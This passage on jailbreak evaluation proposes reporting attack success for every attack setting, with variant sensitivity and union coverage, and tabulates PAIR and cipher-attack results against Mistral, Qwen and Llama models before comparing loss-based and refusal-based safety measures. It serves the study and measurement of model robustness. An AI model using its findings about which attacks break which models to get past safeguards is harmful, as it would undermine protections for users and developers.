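Most attacks have settings to choose, such as a template or a number of rounds, and papers often report only the best result. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose publishing the success rate for every setting, along with two summary figures:

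variant sensitivity = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

union coverage = share of requests that at least one setting breaks

A variant sensitivity of 0 means that every setting works equally well, while a value near 1 means that the best result is unusual. Maple and colleagues tested PAIR and an attack that teaches the model a cipher, using 100 HarmBench requests:

| Attack and model | Settings | Best ASR | Mean ASR | Variant sensitivity | Union coverage |
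|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Cipher, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Cipher, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Cipher, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

On Llama, the best single setting succeeded on 17% of requests, but an attacker who tried all 36 settings would have succeeded on 43%. The table also shows that Mistral resisted PAIR better than Qwen did but was weaker against the cipher attack.

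Variant sensitivity depends heavily on which settings the researchers include, and adding settings that never work raises it without making the model any safer. On Mistral, the cipher attack worked best when all 26 letters stayed unchanged, meaning there was no cipher at all. The six settings of this kind had an average success rate of 65.7%. If Maple and colleagues had tested only those six, variant sensitivity would have been 0.19 instead of 0.80, while union coverage would have fallen only from 100% to 95%.

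Union coverage can make a safe model look vulnerable when the list of settings is long, because the judge's false alarms accumulate over settings as they do over repeated attempts.

A loss could be reported the same way. An evaluator could compute the starting loss for each request in a fixed list of templates, then publish the lowest and average values. This would take one forward pass per template on an ordinary chat model. It could reveal reversals like the one Kapoor and colleagues found between Mistral and the Qwen models.

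### How these measures compare with a loss

| Measure | Cost | Comparability over time | Exposure to training on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting loss | One forward pass per request, or many sampled chains of thought for a reasoning model | Good between similar versions if the target and template stay fixed | High, because a change of wording can raise it |
| Refusal rate on fixed prompts | One answer and a judge per prompt | Good if the prompts and judge stay fixed, until nearly every model passes | High if the prompts or their authors also supply training data |
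| Resistance to adaptive attackers | Many conversations per case | Requires running the same attackers on old and new models | Lower if the attackers stay out of training |
| GPT-Red's success rate | Expensive training, then repeated queries for each attack | Breaks when a stronger version replaces the attacker | High, because GPT-Red also supplies training data |
| Union coverage | One attack per request and setting | Only valid for the same list of settings | Developers can train on a published list |

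OpenAI has not kept its published rates comparable for long. It dropped two prompt-injection tests used in earlier system cards because recent models had saturated them, and Astra's score of 99.99% on another leaves almost no room for improvement. A loss computed on the same cases could keep changing after the failure rate reached zero.

Judges and policies also change. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare its safety scores with those in earlier system cards, and instead reports older models' results beside the new ones. Changes in the judge don't affect a loss, but a developer would still have to recompute it on older models whenever the handling of reasoning changed.

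None of the OpenAI results described here is an attack loss. OpenAI's evaluations hub, which shares safety results for its models, also uses an automated grader to check answers for unsafe content. There is no well-known case of another developer or a technical standard publishing an attack loss as a standing score. Developers may track one internally, since they have the probabilities needed to compute it.
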